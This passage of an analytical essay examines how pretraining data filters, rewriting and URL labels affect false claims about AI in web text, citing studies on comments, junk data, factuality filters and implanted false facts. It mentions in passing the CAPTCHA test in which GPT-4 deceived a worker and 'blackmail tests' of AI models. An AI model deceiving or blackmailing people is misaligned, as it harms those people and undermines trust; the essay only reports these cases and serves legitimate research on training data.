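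Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's collection (0.067%). The comparison understates the role of comments, because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the pages that remain after filtering. If no more than 15% of crawled pages remain, as in *Olmo 3*, pages with comments make up at least 0.9% of the remaining pages.

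These figures measure how much unchecked text gets through, not how much of it is false. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately. Removing all comments would also delete readers' corrections, like the one below the CAPTCHA explainer.

Rewriting does not reliably remove false claims either. In a separate test, Graf and colleagues inserted claims that one company or product was better than a rival into 300 pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages. The claims survived in 65.3% of the pages, compared with about 1% for strings of random characters. If a pipeline paraphrased every page, the overall share would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The inserted claims were mostly opinions, though, and rewriting might remove recognisably false statements more often.

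### Junk text and source labels

Some researchers doubt that filtering will remain necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that junk data significantly reduced how much knowledge a model could store, but in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that the damage depended on model size and length of training. They trained models on an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training, models trained on the unfiltered sample predicted text better than those trained on any filtered version. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped.

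Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only after about 10^30 computing operations of training. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite, so developers still have reason to filter for now.

The experiments with false capitals showed that false text is a different problem from junk. Mohri and colleagues argue that false text is rare in Common Crawl, based on a small check of four subjects. GPT-5 mini compared web pages with the correct answers to test questions, and pages supporting the answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to one in all four subjects. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it.

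None of the subjects was AI, and the ratio could easily be reversed for a popular story such as the CAPTCHA test.

Developers can also label pages with their source instead of deleting them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. This consistently improved models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well as one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels giving a page's topic or quality score did not speed up training.

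Addresses scrambled into meaningless codes served the same purpose, so the benefit seems to come mainly from showing the model which pages belong together. A model might use this grouping to learn that a site is unreliable, but neither paper appears to have tested this with false claims. Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since naming a source in the documents hardly affected what their models believed.

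Source labels would also do little to help when one outlet publishes both accurate and inaccurate text. *TIME* reported that researchers had given GPT-4 a hint in the CAPTCHA test, but also published Max Tegmark's inaccurate summary of the AI Impacts survey.

### Filters that judge facts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests filters that do judge whether claims are true. Each filter removes the claims it judges incorrect from documents about particular subjects, some written by people and some by a language model. The researchers then fine-tune models on the remaining claims and measure how often the models make things up. The paper's subtitle, "Models' Internal Beliefs Can Improve Factuality", suggests one possible filter, the model's own internal signs of which claims are true.

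A filter that judges truth from a model's activations would probably miss popular errors, because the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted mostly resembled true statements in the model's activations. It could even discard a correct account that contradicts an error the model has learned.

Unlike fine-tuning datasets, pretraining datasets are also too large to check one claim at a time. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, running a classifier with eight billion parameters over the whole crawl would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours. Yandex first discarded most pages using models that needed less compute, then ran the large classifier on only about 5% of the pages. Looking up every claim on every page would take far more compute.

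### What filtering costs

Filters also discard useful pages. Yandex searched the web for pages that helped answer its factual test questions, then checked whether an earlier version of its training data contained them. Only 35% were in the final data. Another 24% were in the raw crawl but had been filtered out, and the remaining 41% had never been crawled. The filters had therefore removed about four in ten of the useful pages they received.

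FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps more text about education and history and less about business, finance and law. So it probably keeps less news about AI companies, whether or not that news is accurate.

Yandex's tests cover only facts that do not change, because its assistant relies on search for recent information. A developer who tunes a filter on such tests will not notice if the training data are full of outdated AI benchmark scores.

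Rewriting can also help a model learn errors. In a small experiment by Yandex, adding rewrites and questions to repeated encyclopedia pages raised a model's score on a factual test by 6.9 points compared with training on the repeated pages alone. Such a mixture would probably help a model learn false claims too, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents made models use false facts in more situations.

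A filter that targets a known error could also remove pages that debunk it. Deleting every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove the papers that use this nonsense phrase, but also the Retraction Watch article about them. The blocklist of AI-related terms that Tice and colleagues used was similarly crude and removed neutral reporting.

A filter that looks for an error's usual wording could even raise the ratio of pages that repeat the error to pages that debunk it. Suppose that 100 pages repeat an error and ten debunk it. Pages that repeat the error often paraphrase it, so the filter removes 60 of them. Debunkings tend to quote the exact words, so it removes nine of the ten. The training data would then contain 40 false pages for every debunking, compared with ten before. None of these studies measured how often filters remove debunkings, and how much a model learns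 from a debunking is also unclear.

None of the studies measured whether filtering makes errors about AI more or less common in training data. The comparison would not be expensive, because the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are public. Researchers could collect pages about well-documented events, such as the CAPTCHA and blackmail tests, check each page against the record, and run them all through the filters. If a share e of the pages is wrong, and the filters keep a fraction w of the wrong pages and r of the accurate ones, the share of wrong pages afterwards is

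ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

Suppose that 30% of pages are wrong, and that the filters keep 10% of those but only 5% of the accurate ones, because the accurate ones are more technical. The filters would remove 90% of the wrong pages, but the share of wrong pages would rise from 30% to 46%. Researchers would need to report both the number of wrong pages and their share, because the training experiments have not settled which matters more.
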